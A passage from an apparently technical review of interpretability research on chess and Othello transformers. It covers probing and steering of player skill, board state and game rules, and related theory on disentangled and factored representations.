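Training clearly made both skill and position easier to decode from the model. But the baseline needed here is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the position, not the score from a model with random weights. A position at turn 30 holds plenty of clues to skill. For example, if White has left a queen undefended, White probably isn't rated above 2050. Karvonen doesn't report a position-only baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 90.5% accuracy depends on information beyond the position. We also don't know the highest accuracy possible, because one game doesn't fully reveal a player's rating.

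The square probes work best at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one, while the skill probes work best at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while estimating skill in parallel, and that the skill estimate then influences the choice among the moves. That is plausible, but the last layers also hold the prediction of the next move. Predicting strong moves is a sign of high skill, so a late probe might partly infer skill from the predicted move. The difference in depth also doesn't show whether the two concepts overlap within any one layer.

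### Building a skill vector

Karvonen built the skill vector in two ways. The first subtracts the skill probe's weights for "low" from its weights for "high". The second subtracts the average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from the average over 2,000 games by strong players, again between turns 25 and 35. Karvonen added the vector at every character to raise the network's skill and subtracted it to lower the skill.

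The difference of averages worked better for raising skill, as the work on reading and writing directions would suggest. But it also includes any average difference between the positions that strong and weak players reach by the middle of a game.

Karvonen tested the vectors in games against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, with 5,000 games per condition. Draws counted as half a win. In half the conditions, the games began with 20 random moves.

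| Network and start | No steering | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, raising skill helped only a little. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training data, rated 1,690, is already better than the network, so it can gain little by imitating someone stronger.

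When games started with 20 random moves, the larger network's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The unfamiliar positions may have contributed, but a network trained to continue human games also has a reason to play badly after random moves, because they resemble a weak player's. If a certain kind of blunder is ten times as common among weak players as among strong ones, two such blunders shift the odds towards a weak player by a factor of 100, and 20 random moves contain many. The best prediction of the next move is then one a weak player would make. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified White as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost win rate in both networks.

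A reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's first post about the network, suggested that random openings might simply push every match towards an even result, whoever is playing. Karvonen checked this by playing Stockfish's level 2 against its level 0. Level 2 scored 81.2% both from the normal start and after 20 random moves. Level 2 always played White, which may have helped it, but the control makes it unlikely that the openings alone caused the network's sharp drop in performance.

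### Deleting a piece

Karvonen also edited the network's internal representation of the board. In each of 5,000 positions, the procedure found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations. If the edit works, the network should play moves that are legal on a board without the piece. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on that board after the edit, compared with 40.5% without it. Searching for a suitable edit strength in each position raised the rate to about 98%, but this is an upper bound because the search used the legality of the moves to pick the strength.

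The edits also had side effects. In the published example, Karvonen deleted a white pawn on C2, which removed it from the board readout but also made the other white pawns less distinct. This resembles the Othello edit to A1 that also flipped B2, and it has the same possible causes. Karvonen doesn't report how much the probe directions for different pawns overlap, or how large the side effect is on average.

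In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) made the same kind of edit about 500,000 times in a 12-layer chess network. They also tested a random vector of the same length, a control that Baldwin's study lacks. The random vector left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. The probe's vector left it unchanged 0.05% of the time and put 88.8% of the probability on moves that were legal without the deleted piece. The effect at that length therefore depends on the vector's direction, not on its size alone.

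A preprint of the same study reports that edits worked best at layers 3 to 7, although probes decoded the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where the network uses the information. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from skill and board probes being most accurate at different layers.

### Did the position survive the change of skill?

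The obvious test is to run the square probes while steering skill, but Karvonen doesn't report doing this. Karvonen did check move legality, and over 98% of moves stayed legal whether the vector raised or lowered skill.

Move legality is a weak test of how well a network represents the board. Even when the edited board lacks the piece that the network was about to move, 40.5% of the unedited network's moves are still legal on it. If the removed piece were chosen at random, most legal moves would remain legal, as Karvonen notes in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. A steered network could therefore represent a bishop in the corner incorrectly and still pass the test easily.

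The threshold is also looser than it looks, because an illegal-move rate of 2% would be ten times the larger network's rate without steering, which is about 0.2%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 would rise from about 8% to 55%.

Models that usually make legal moves in ordinary games can also have large gaps in their grasp of the rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) set five automated opponents against 24 networks trained on game moves, starting after 1,000 different openings. For most of the networks, at least one opponent exposed a mismatch with the real rules nearly every time, and the paper concludes that the networks' implicit world models "are not sound".

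The test is weaker still because some of the edits were made in late layers. In the smaller network, deleting a piece at the last layer alone gave 42.5% legal moves, hardly more than the 41.0% without an edit. The network has apparently finished using its representation of the board by then, so damaging it wouldn't affect the moves. In the larger network, the best vector for raising skill acted only on the last five of 16 layers, while the one for lowering skill acted on 15, which makes lowering skill the more demanding test of legality.

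The win rates are better evidence, at least when the vector raises skill. The network went from winning 16.7% of its games to winning 43.2%, which would be unlikely if it no longer represented the pieces accurately. Its representation of the board must have remained usable, though the gain from stronger play could have outweighed some damage. When the vector lowers skill, the win rate can't distinguish a damaged representation from a weaker simulated player, because both lead to lost games. Testing a random vector of the same length would help to separate the two, but Karvonen doesn't report that test for skill.

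Still, the random openings separated odd positions from weak players, which usually go together in the training games. The steered network played strong moves from odd positions, so the skill in its predictions can be changed, at least partly, without a matching change in the position. This does not show whether the board representation stayed exactly the same, but that would be easy to check. At 99.6% accuracy, the square probes make about one error in every four positions, so even slight damage would be visible, and Karvonen has published the networks and the code.

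### Does the route to a position leave a trace?

Davis and colleagues report a result that seems to leave no room for Karvonen's skill estimate. They conclude that their chess network is path-independent, meaning that its activations depend on the position and not on the moves that led there. In symbols, if two move lists u₁ and u₂ lead to the same board, then

f(u₁) ≈ f(u₂),

where f gives the activations at some layer.

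If a network were fully path-independent, its activations would depend only on the position, and so would the output of any probe trained on them. For example, two games might reach the same position, one after White gives away a knight and Black promptly gives one back, the other after an ordinary exchange of knights. The first game is much better evidence of weak players, but the probe would have to give the same skill estimate for both. It could still infer skill from the position, but not from any part of the game's history that the position doesn't reveal.

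Such a network would also predict human moves less well than it could. *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced the chess network of the same name, defends showing a network only the current position by calling the effects of history on human decisions "anecdotally small". That may well be right for Maia-2, which receives the players' ratings as an input. But Karvonen's network has to infer the rating, and the history is useful for that even if players don't think about it.

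The test by Davis and colleagues supports a much weaker claim than the one they make. They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended in the same arrangement of pieces, and kept the groups with at least ten members. They then measured the cosine similarity of activations within each group and subtracted the overall average similarity. The excess was 0.04 at the input, rose fairly steadily with depth, and reached 0.70 after the last layer. Chance could not plausibly explain the excess at any layer.

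This rejects the hypothesis that games with the same position are no more alike than any two games, which we would expect to be false for a network that tracks the board. To support path independence, activations for the same position would have to be nearly identical, which a high cosine doesn't guarantee. Suppose a network stores the position with a strength of 5 and the skill estimate in a perpendicular direction with a strength of 1. For a strong and a weak player in the same position, the activations are (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their cosine is 24/26, or 0.92, but a probe could read the skill perfectly.

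The choice of games probably also makes the result look stronger than it is. Positions that end ten or more of the 200,000 sequences must mostly be common opening positions, where the players have had little chance to reveal their skill. Games that share an opening position usually also share their length and often their last move, unlike random pairs. A stricter baseline would compare games with the same length and last move but different boards.

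Exact path independence would be a mistake in chess, because the same arrangement of pieces can allow different moves depending on how it was reached. For example, a king that has moved and returned to its square can no longer castle.

In another network, the route to a position did affect the predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether Othello networks predict the same next moves after different openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on real games failed for most pairs of openings. Karvonen considered this network's training set too small, so the failure may come from poor tracking of the board rather than a memory of how people play.

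The two chess results are compatible. Davis and colleagues showed that the position accounts for much of what the activations have in common, but they didn't probe for skill. Karvonen showed that skill can be read from the activations and steered, but didn't compare different move sequences that lead to the same position. Both findings would hold in a network with a large component for the board and a small one for skill, or in a network that inferred skill entirely from the position.

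A simple experiment could test whether a network's estimate of a player's skill depends only on the current position. It would add a useless detour to the start of a game, in which both sides bring out a knight and then put it back. This restores the starting position, so the rest of the game can continue unchanged. If the skill estimate at a later move drops while the outputs of the square probes still show the same board, the network keeps evidence about the player that the position lacks. The detour also shifts the move numbers, so a control would need a harmless change of the same length.

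### When the network receives the rating separately

*Playing Dumb*, the November 2026 study of Maia-2, measured how well the position can be read at different skill settings, which Karvonen had not done. Maia-2 predicts human moves at 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers could change the rating while keeping the position fixed, which breaks the correlation between the two.

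Probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a piece on a given square is under threat or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, averaged about 96% accuracy after each of the network's two transformer blocks, on balanced data where guessing gives 50%. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across player ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Together with the transfer of probes between skill levels described earlier, this shows that the position can be read separately from skill.

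Maia-2's design makes this much easier than it would be for Karvonen's network. A separate part of the network encodes the position without any access to the rating. The rating enters later, and only through the attention queries, the vectors that control which pieces of information each token draws on:

query = query from the position + term from the ratings.

Maia-2 receives the player's rating and the board as separate inputs, though the rating can change how the network combines facts about the position. Karvonen's network must compute both skill and position from the same string of characters. The stable board probes in Maia-2 show that separate inputs can stay separate through two blocks, but they don't show that a network would separate skill from position on its own.

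At low ratings, Maia-2 seems to blunder because its final layer, which turns activations into moves, doesn't use the information about threats that the network still encodes. The study examined over a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at the highest. The researchers retrained only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest band of ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on activations from the highest rating still gave 80.0%, so the new layer hadn't simply learned to correct the low-rated activations.

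The network evidently had the information needed for the better move, in a form that a linear layer could use. But the figure is less general than it seems, because each new layer specialized in one concept and trained on positions where acting on that concept was correct. On other concepts, the new layers did worse on average than the original layer in every band above the lowest. According to the study, successful repair at the output also doesn't show where the network itself uses the rating, which enters earlier.

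A second intervention left the weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to amplify features associated with the relevant concept. The share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when randomly chosen features were amplified. When the researchers ran the old probes on the edited activations, average accuracy changed by 0.86 points, just inside the one-point margin they had set for calling it practically unchanged. This is good evidence that an edit can improve the model's choice of move while the encoded position stays readable. However, the edit amplified information about the position and didn't steer skill itself.

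Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, shows where the rating affects the successor network, Maia-3, which has eight layers. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. The average depth of the layers, weighted by these changes, measures how deep in the network the computation behind the move takes place. For knight moves that attack the king and queen together, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose. For the same tactic with other pieces, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper.

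One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper ones became four to eight times as important for the knight moves as the rating rose. Growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain this shift, because the contributions to blunders also moved to deeper layers as the blunders became less probable. Litman didn't probe the encoded position, but these results and those from Maia-2 together suggest that a higher rating changes how the network uses the encoded facts about the position and leaves the facts themselves intact. If so, changing only the skill should still alter much of the later computation about the position. A test for spillover would have to distinguish that expected change from damage to the network's encoding of the board.

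### The style of individual players

Skill is a single number, but players of equal strength can have very different habits. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) represented each player by the average of vectors computed from their games. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) learned a vector of 256 numbers for each of 47,864 players and used it to adjust a chess network's weights so that the network played like that person. Given 100 games by one player, the method identified the player among all 47,864 in 94.4% of cases.

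Omi and colleagues could also change a player's style. To make a player more willing to endanger kings, for example, they averaged the vectors of players who scored high on that trait, subtracted the population average, and added the difference to the player's own vector. Across 2,000 players, the chosen trait rose with "modest impact on other attributes". They measured these attributes by applying Stockfish's evaluation rules to the moves the network chose. The network receives the board as an input, and they didn't test whether its encoding of the board changed.

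In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess network to follow descriptions such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". When the prompt asked for an early queen trade, a final round of training raised the share of games with one from 53% to 67%. Playing strength without a prompt stayed at about 1,795 Elo. The system blocks illegal moves, so even the legality of its moves can't show whether the network tracks the board.

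Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to Karvonen's, *Mixture of Masters*. They made ten copies of Karvonen's larger network and trained each on one grandmaster's games. The copies differed only slightly in style. On average, a copy predicted 48.3% of its own master's moves, while the other copies predicted 46.6%. To find which layers differed most, they ran pairs of copies on the same positions and measured the distance between their activations. The distance was larger on games played by either copy's master than on games played by others, and this effect was strongest in layers 10 to 14.

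Karvonen's square probes are also most accurate around those layers, so the style training changed the network most distinctively where the board is easiest to read. The change may be unrelated to the board representation. It may also come partly from the positions, since each master's games contain favourite openings that the copy saw often in training. Frisoni and colleagues report how often the copies play legal moves, but they report no board probe. Because all ten copies began as the same network, one could run Karvonen's original square probes on each to see whether learning a style changed the board representation.

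## Do models trained on two rule sets keep the rules apart from the board?

A player's style or skill affects which moves the player chooses, but the moves alone still determine the board. When the rules are hidden, and a network sees only moves that could come from either of two games, the same list of moves can lead to two different boards. Chawla and colleagues created this situation in MetaOthello, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their networks have to infer the game from the moves, much as Baldwin's had to infer the player type.

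### Four games on one board

| Game | Legal moves | Effect on flanked discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Must flank enemy discs | All flip |
| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | Only the two at the ends of each line flip |
| DelFlank | Must touch one of the player's own discs | All leave the board |
| Iago | As in Classic | All flip |

DelFlank also starts from a more spread-out position. Iago has the same rules as Classic, but a fixed permutation scrambles the symbols, so the symbol for one square in Classic stands for another square in Iago.

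For each game, Chawla and colleagues generated 20 million sequences of random legal moves. They trained some networks on one game and others on an equal mixture of two, without labels identifying the game. All the networks used the Othello-GPT architecture. Predictions were scored on a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all moves and 1 means matching the best possible probabilities. The mixed networks scored between 0.983 and 0.996, about 0.005 below the single-game networks.

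### One set of directions for two boards

To test whether a mixed network keeps a separate board representation for each game, Chawla and colleagues trained one linear board probe per game on the same network. Each probe has 192 directions, one for each possible state (mine, yours or empty) of each of the 64 squares. They then measured the cosine similarity between matching directions in the two probes, before and after rotating all of one probe's directions together to fit the other's as closely as possible.

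| Probes compared | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | About 0.95 | Up to 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline | 0.03 | 0.68 |

A rotation doesn't change the angles between the directions in a set, so a close fit means that the directions for different squares are arranged the same way in both games, even if they lie in different parts of activation space. With 192 directions in 512 dimensions, a rotation can make even random sets look alike, so DelFlank's 0.90 is weaker evidence of a shared arrangement than it seems.

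Chawla and colleagues next tested whether a probe from one game could edit the other game's board. They changed a disc's colour or erased the disc by adding the probe's direction at all eight layers, then counted errors in the predicted legal moves. The other game's probe worked nearly as well as the game's own.

This is unsurprising for NoMidFlip because the two probes supply almost the same vector. The DelFlank result is more informative, but it could occur without identical encodings. If the vectors have equal length, a Classic vector still pushes about two-thirds as far along the DelFlank direction as a DelFlank vector does. Chawla and colleagues note that editing every layer may push harder than necessary, so two-thirds may be enough.

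How well editing works also depends on the rules, and probe accuracy doesn't reveal this. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a separate network on each of several Othello variants. In one variant, a player may place a disc next to any of their own, as in DelFlank, but flanked discs still flip. Linear probes read this variant's board well, but edits with the same probes scored only +0.35, compared with +0.82 for standard Othello, on a scale from −1 (predictions fit the old board) to +1 (predictions fit the new one). Another method, which computed a whole new activation vector from the desired board, reached +0.66. The network could therefore use an edited board, but the probe's directions were a poor way to make the edit.

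Brodjian and colleagues edited at a single layer in this test, and their variant keeps the flips, so their result doesn't contradict the transfer to DelFlank. But it weakens the claim "nearly as well as the game's own probe", since that probe may not edit well. In their most extreme variant, discs never flip and each square always receives the same colour. Probes read the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but no editing method could change them. Because the square determines the colour in this variant, a network has no reason to represent colour separately.

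### The same rules in scrambled symbols

Classic and Iago have identical rules, but a model trained on both doesn't necessarily represent their boards along the same directions. Before rotation, Classic and Iago probes are no more similar than random probes, so a Classic probe can't be expected to decode an Iago board.

A single rotation nevertheless links the network's activations for Classic and Iago games. Chawla and colleagues estimated it from paired activations across all layers. They then fed the network a Classic game, rotated the activations at one layer, and compared the output with the correct moves in Iago's symbols. The score was close to that for real Iago games at every layer except the last, where no later layers remain to process the rotated activations. Without the rotation, the score was about −2.9, far worse than guessing. Chawla and colleagues don't conclude that the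 network has one board representation, since two copies with the same structure would give the same result.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) found a similar mismatch in an earlier experiment, reported in *mOthello*. They trained networks on Othello games written in two "languages", each with its own symbol for every square. A probe trained on one language classified only 53% of squares correctly in the other. When the languages shared two symbols, accuracy rose to 97%. They applied their probes without a rotation, so the 53% is compatible with a matching structure like Iago's.

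The board directions therefore seem to coincide when the games share symbols, not simply because the rules are the same. In Baldwin's styled games, all four player types share both symbols and rules, so a model trained on them probably encodes the board the same way for each type. This doesn't establish whether the model represents style separately from the board.

### When one list of moves means two boards

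Classic and NoMidFlip are the same game until a player flanks a line of three or more discs. If black flanks three white discs in a row, all three turn black in Classic, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. Later moves may be legal on both boards, on one or on neither. Chawla and colleagues call a list of moves ambiguous if it is legal in both games but leads to different boards with different legal moves.

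The best prediction after an ambiguous list s mixes the two games. Write C for Classic, N for NoMidFlip, and n for the number of legal moves on each board. Then

P(x | s) = P(C | s) × [x legal in C]/n_C + P(N | s) × [x legal in N]/n_N,

where each bracket is 1 if the move is legal in that game and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the two games are equally probable, Classic has eight legal moves, NoMidFlip has ten, and six are legal in both. Each shared move should get a probability of 0.5/8 + 0.5/10 = 0.1125. A move legal only in Classic should get 0.0625, and one legal only in NoMidFlip 0.05.

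The next move changes the odds between the games. A move legal only in Classic rules out NoMidFlip. A move legal in both games raises the probability of Classic from 50% to 56%, because a random Classic player chooses it with probability 1/8 and a random NoMidFlip player with probability 1/10. To compute these odds exactly, a network needs the number of legal moves on both boards at every turn.

This is hard to reconcile with a single set of board directions. Part of the explanation is that the two probes' directions for a square were less similar the more often the square's state differed between the two games after an ambiguous list. Chawla and colleagues calculated this frequency for each square, and it explained 35% of the variation in similarity at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical, since a square in either game stays occupied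 once someone has played on it.

Some of this pattern would appear whatever the network did, because the two probes learn from different labels on exactly those squares. But the labels are the same at every layer, so they can't explain why the relationship strengthens with depth.

Chawla and colleagues don't settle why the two sets of directions are interchangeable for editing yet carry different information about ambiguous games. They suggest that nonlinear mechanisms may be involved, but the explanation may be simpler. Two directions with a cosine of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, and the part of one perpendicular to the other is 0.31 times its length. An edit along either direction has almost the same effect, but a probe could use the small perpendicular part to distinguish the two boards.

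### Locating the game signal

To look for an estimate of which game was being played, Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer to predict the exact probability that the game was Classic, calculated with Bayes' rule. As a floor in Garg's sense, they also trained a linear probe on only the list of which move came at which turn. Probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than this floor. Probes from layer 5 onwards did better, and their estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average.

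When the researchers ended an ambiguous list of moves with one legal only in Classic, the probes' estimated probability of NoMidFlip dropped towards zero. This drop was most reliable at layers 5 and 6, and less reliable in longer games.

A network trained on one game already has some of the evidence needed to tell which game's rules apply. *From States to Dynamics* replaced single moves in Othello games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations to detect the replacements. The probe classified 89% of moves correctly. In a network trained on both games, a violation of one game's rules is strong evidence for the other, so the network could use a similar signal to estimate which game is being played. But the study didn't test whether Othello-GPT uses the signal. Legality also follows from the board and the move, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network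 encodes the rules separately from the board.

### Steering from Classic to NoMidFlip

Chawla and colleagues subtracted the game probe's weights for Classic from its weights for NoMidFlip and added the difference to the network's activations on ambiguous lists. At layer 5, this edit moved the network's predictions significantly towards NoMidFlip's legal moves. The same kind of edit had little or no effect at layers 1 to 4 and only a small one at layers 6 to 8.

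The comparison between layers helps to rule out the possibility that the vector simply makes certain squares more probable. If it did, it should work at least as well near the output as in earlier layers. The moves that distinguish NoMidFlip also vary from position to position, so a fixed vector can favour them consistently only if later layers combine it with information about the position.

The edit hardly changed how accurately the NoMidFlip probes read the board in later layers, even on the squares where the games differ. This would be expected if the network has information about both boards and the game signal only determines how much weight each gets. The game can then be changed without changing the board, which meets the third definition of "separately", at least as measured by these probes.

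Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a comparable arrangement in small transformers that had to infer a hidden task, such as which of several loaded dice had produced a sequence. In the middle layers, the activations were approximately

h ≈ average + Σₖ P(task k | sequence) θₖ + encoding of the latest symbol,

where θₖ is a vector for task k. With two tasks, the vectors are opposites, because they must add up to zero. The sum then reduces to (2p − 1)θ₁, where p is the probability of the first task, so a single direction carries the network's estimate. Steering along it would act like new evidence about the task.

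This formula may not fully apply to Othello. It applies when the next symbol depends only on the task and the last few symbols, whereas an Othello board depends on every move so far. The arrangement broke down when Yan and colleagues hid a long string of matching brackets in random text, which also creates long-range dependence.

### Steering from Classic to DelFlank

The results differed for the second pair, Classic and DelFlank. Few DelFlank games stay legal under Classic rules for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal under both rule sets at move 5, 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A longer move list that is legal under both therefore almost certainly comes from Classic, so the network gains almost nothing by also tracking the DelFlank board.

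On ambiguous lists, the Classic probe at layer 5 classified 99% of squares correctly, while the DelFlank probe classified only 67% correctly. The network seems to represent mainly the Classic board for these lists.

Steering towards DelFlank worked in the first few layers but had almost no effect at layer 5. Early in the game, it achieved about 75% of the possible improvement in predicting DelFlank moves, but only about 30% by move 30. Steering at layer 1 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%.

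Chawla and colleagues interpret this as a different mechanism, in which the early signal selects the board that the network goes on to compute. Baldwin's turn edit similarly led the network to rebuild the board over the following layers. But accuracy could also rise without any rebuilding. If the added vector persists in the residual stream, it shifts the DelFlank probe's scores by a fixed amount, which could improve accuracy by, for example, making the probe answer "empty" more often. Ruling this out would require showing that the improvement depends on the position and exceeds what the best fixed shift could achieve.

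### How far this applies to player type

The NoMidFlip result shows that a network can use largely the same board encoding in two contexts. The network also keeps an estimate of which context it is in, and researchers can steer that estimate with little effect on the board readout. A network trained on styled games could do the same, so the board disturbance that followed Baldwin's style edit isn't inevitable when a model infers hidden context.

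But a successful edit of the rules may have to change the representation of the board, whereas any change in it after a style edit is spillover. The rise in DelFlank accuracy may therefore be the intended effect here, though it would count as a fault in a style experiment.

The correlations also differ. A top-left player crowds the upper rows, whereas Classic and NoMidFlip share most of their rules and probably produce similar-looking boards. Relying on particular squares would then help a probe for the game less, so its direction should contain less information about the board. The clean result for NoMidFlip may therefore reflect a weaker correlation rather than better separation inside the network. The measurements differ too, since Baldwin saw the greatest disturbance immediately after the edit, while Chawla and colleagues report the readout in later layers. They also trained each network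 only once, with equal shares of the two games.

A closer comparison would use two games that differ only in which moves are legal, such as Classic and the variant by Brodjian and colleagues that has neighbour placement and ordinary flips. Any list of moves legal in both would lead to the same board, so the game, like a style, would affect only the choice of the next move. The game would still be correlated with the board, because the two games tend to fill it differently. If steering the game in a network trained on both left the board readout intact at the edited layer, that would be much stronger evidence that a network can separate a context from a board correlated with it.

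## Does theory predict separate encodings for correlated concepts?

If a player's style and a crowded corner always occurred together, a network that stored them as two separate numbers would make the same predictions as one that stored a single number for both. If training still favored one arrangement, the reason would have to be the architecture or the training procedure. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias.

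Real correlations are weaker than this, so the data contain some games in which one concept occurs without the other. Work on image models showed that an inductive bias is still needed when the correlation is imperfect.

### What image models showed

The early theory concerned variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers, called codes, and rebuild the image from them. Researchers normally model the codes as varying independently, and they hoped that each code would come to represent one property of the image, such as an object's size or colour, without labelled training data.

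Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the images alone can't guarantee this. The idea is easiest to see with two independent properties a and b that both follow the same bell curve. Define two new codes,

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as a and b. A model that stores u and v, and converts them back to a and b before drawing the image, produces the same images as a model that stores a and b. But a change in a changes both u and v. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent properties with a probability density.

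Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings affected how well the models separated concepts more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to tell without labels which models had separated them well.

Correlation makes disentangling even harder for these models. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of body height and foot length. If a model has one code for each and draws the codes independently, it will generate tall people with tiny feet far too often. It can match the data perfectly only if its codes mix the two properties. For example, if height and foot length follow bell curves with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent however strongly the two are correlated, so a model with one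 code for the sum, or overall size, and one for the difference would fit exactly.

The experiments gave similar results. In pictures of simple 3D scenes, Träuble and colleagues correlated the size of an object with the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, one code typically followed the trend of both properties growing together, and another followed departures from that trend. A score for how hard the two properties were to separate rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger. The score for other pairs of properties stayed at about 0.09.

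The mixing was fairly superficial, however. A model with mixed codes could still rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data. Fitting a linear correction on just 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single property worked better, and often gave perfect separation even though the pairs contained the same correlation.

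Only part of this applies to games. The argument against separate codes assumes that codes vary independently, but training a transformer to predict moves doesn't require that. The training loss doesn't penalize activations that are correlated across games, so correlation alone is no reason to expect the model to mix style with the board. Games also supply something similar to the paired images, because two successive positions have different boards but the same player type. Next-move training doesn't explicitly compare such pairs, so this only hints that the data might help. The more general point from Locatello and colleagues still applies. Good predictions don't determine the internal arrangement, so a theory has to explain which arrangement training favors.

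### Joint and factored beliefs

Shai and colleagues offer a theory of this kind for sequence models. They start from the information a network needs to predict well. If hidden facts influence the sequence, the best predictor keeps a belief about them (a probability for each possible hidden state) and updates it after every symbol.

Take two hidden facts with two possible values each. A joint belief gives a probability to each of the four combinations. The four must add up to one, so it takes three numbers. If the two facts are independent given everything seen so far, then

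P(first, second | sequence) = P(first | sequence) × P(second | sequence),

and two numbers are enough, one for each fact. This is the factored belief. The saving grows quickly. For the five hidden processes in the main experiments, it is the difference between the 242 dimensions (3⁵ − 1) and the 10 (5 × 2) mentioned earlier.

Factoring loses nothing under two conditions. The belief has to be a product at the start, and each new symbol has to preserve the product. To state the second condition, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from one to the other while producing the symbol x. The table must split into one table per process:

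T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾.

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the large table is the product of one entry from each small table. Given x, a predictor can therefore update its belief about each process without using its beliefs about the others.

This condition allows the processes to be correlated, because it requires them to be independent only given a particular sequence, not across sequences. One process may influence another, as long as the symbols reveal the influence. The beliefs about the two processes are then correlated across sequences, but within each sequence the joint belief is still the product of the two.

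A simple case shows how the condition can fail. Two independent hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a symbol reports both of them. Half the time, the symbol is instead chosen at random from the four possible reports. After a report of (1, 1), the probability that both bits are 1 is 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.125. Each bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.75. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 0.5625 instead of 0.625, so the factored belief underestimates how often the bits agree. The bits are correlated after the report because the observer doesn't know whether it was genuine, and that uncertainty affects both bits.

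### What small transformers learned

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for the outputs of all five processes. There were 432 such symbols, and nothing in them showed that they had parts. The researchers then counted how many dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variance in the last layer's activations.

With five independent processes, the dimension count fell from about 100 before training to 11. By this measure, a factored belief would need 10 and a joint belief 135. Networks with 480 dimensions also factored the belief, though they had enough room for the whole joint belief, so lack of room can't explain the result. The five processes occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions for the separate processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for all of them together,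 so the subspaces overlapped little.

In a second experiment the processes formed a chain, in which the behaviour of each depended on the output of those before it. This case is more relevant to style and board because the beliefs are correlated across sequences. The number of dimensions again fell to about 10, and linear regression recovered the belief about each process accurately. This rules out a joint belief, but the five planes could span ten dimensions without being at right angles to one another. The earlier overlap result came from varying one process at a time, which can't be done here because it requires independent processes.

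The third experiment replaced some of the symbols with random ones, as in the example with two bits, so that factoring lost information. At every noise level, with up to half of all symbols replaced, the networks first reached about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when there was little noise, but later used more dimensions when there was more, which improved their predictions. In all three experiments, the networks factored early and stopped doing so only gradually, when better predictions required it. Simple recurrent networks, an older type, also factored, but wider ones did so less sharply.

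*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) extended the theory to agents that react to each other, a setting closer to a player facing a board. It proved that if the joint belief about two such agents starts as a product of separate beliefs, it remains one as long as the sequence shows what both agents do. In a transformer trained on one such pair, linear probes recovered the belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

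Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the beliefs could be changed one at a time. They used an interchange intervention to replace the belief about one agent with the one from another sequence, then compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal predictor holding the edited beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the ideal effect, so it changed the network's predictions and not just a probe's output. However, they could not effectively steer some of the other processes they tried with this method.

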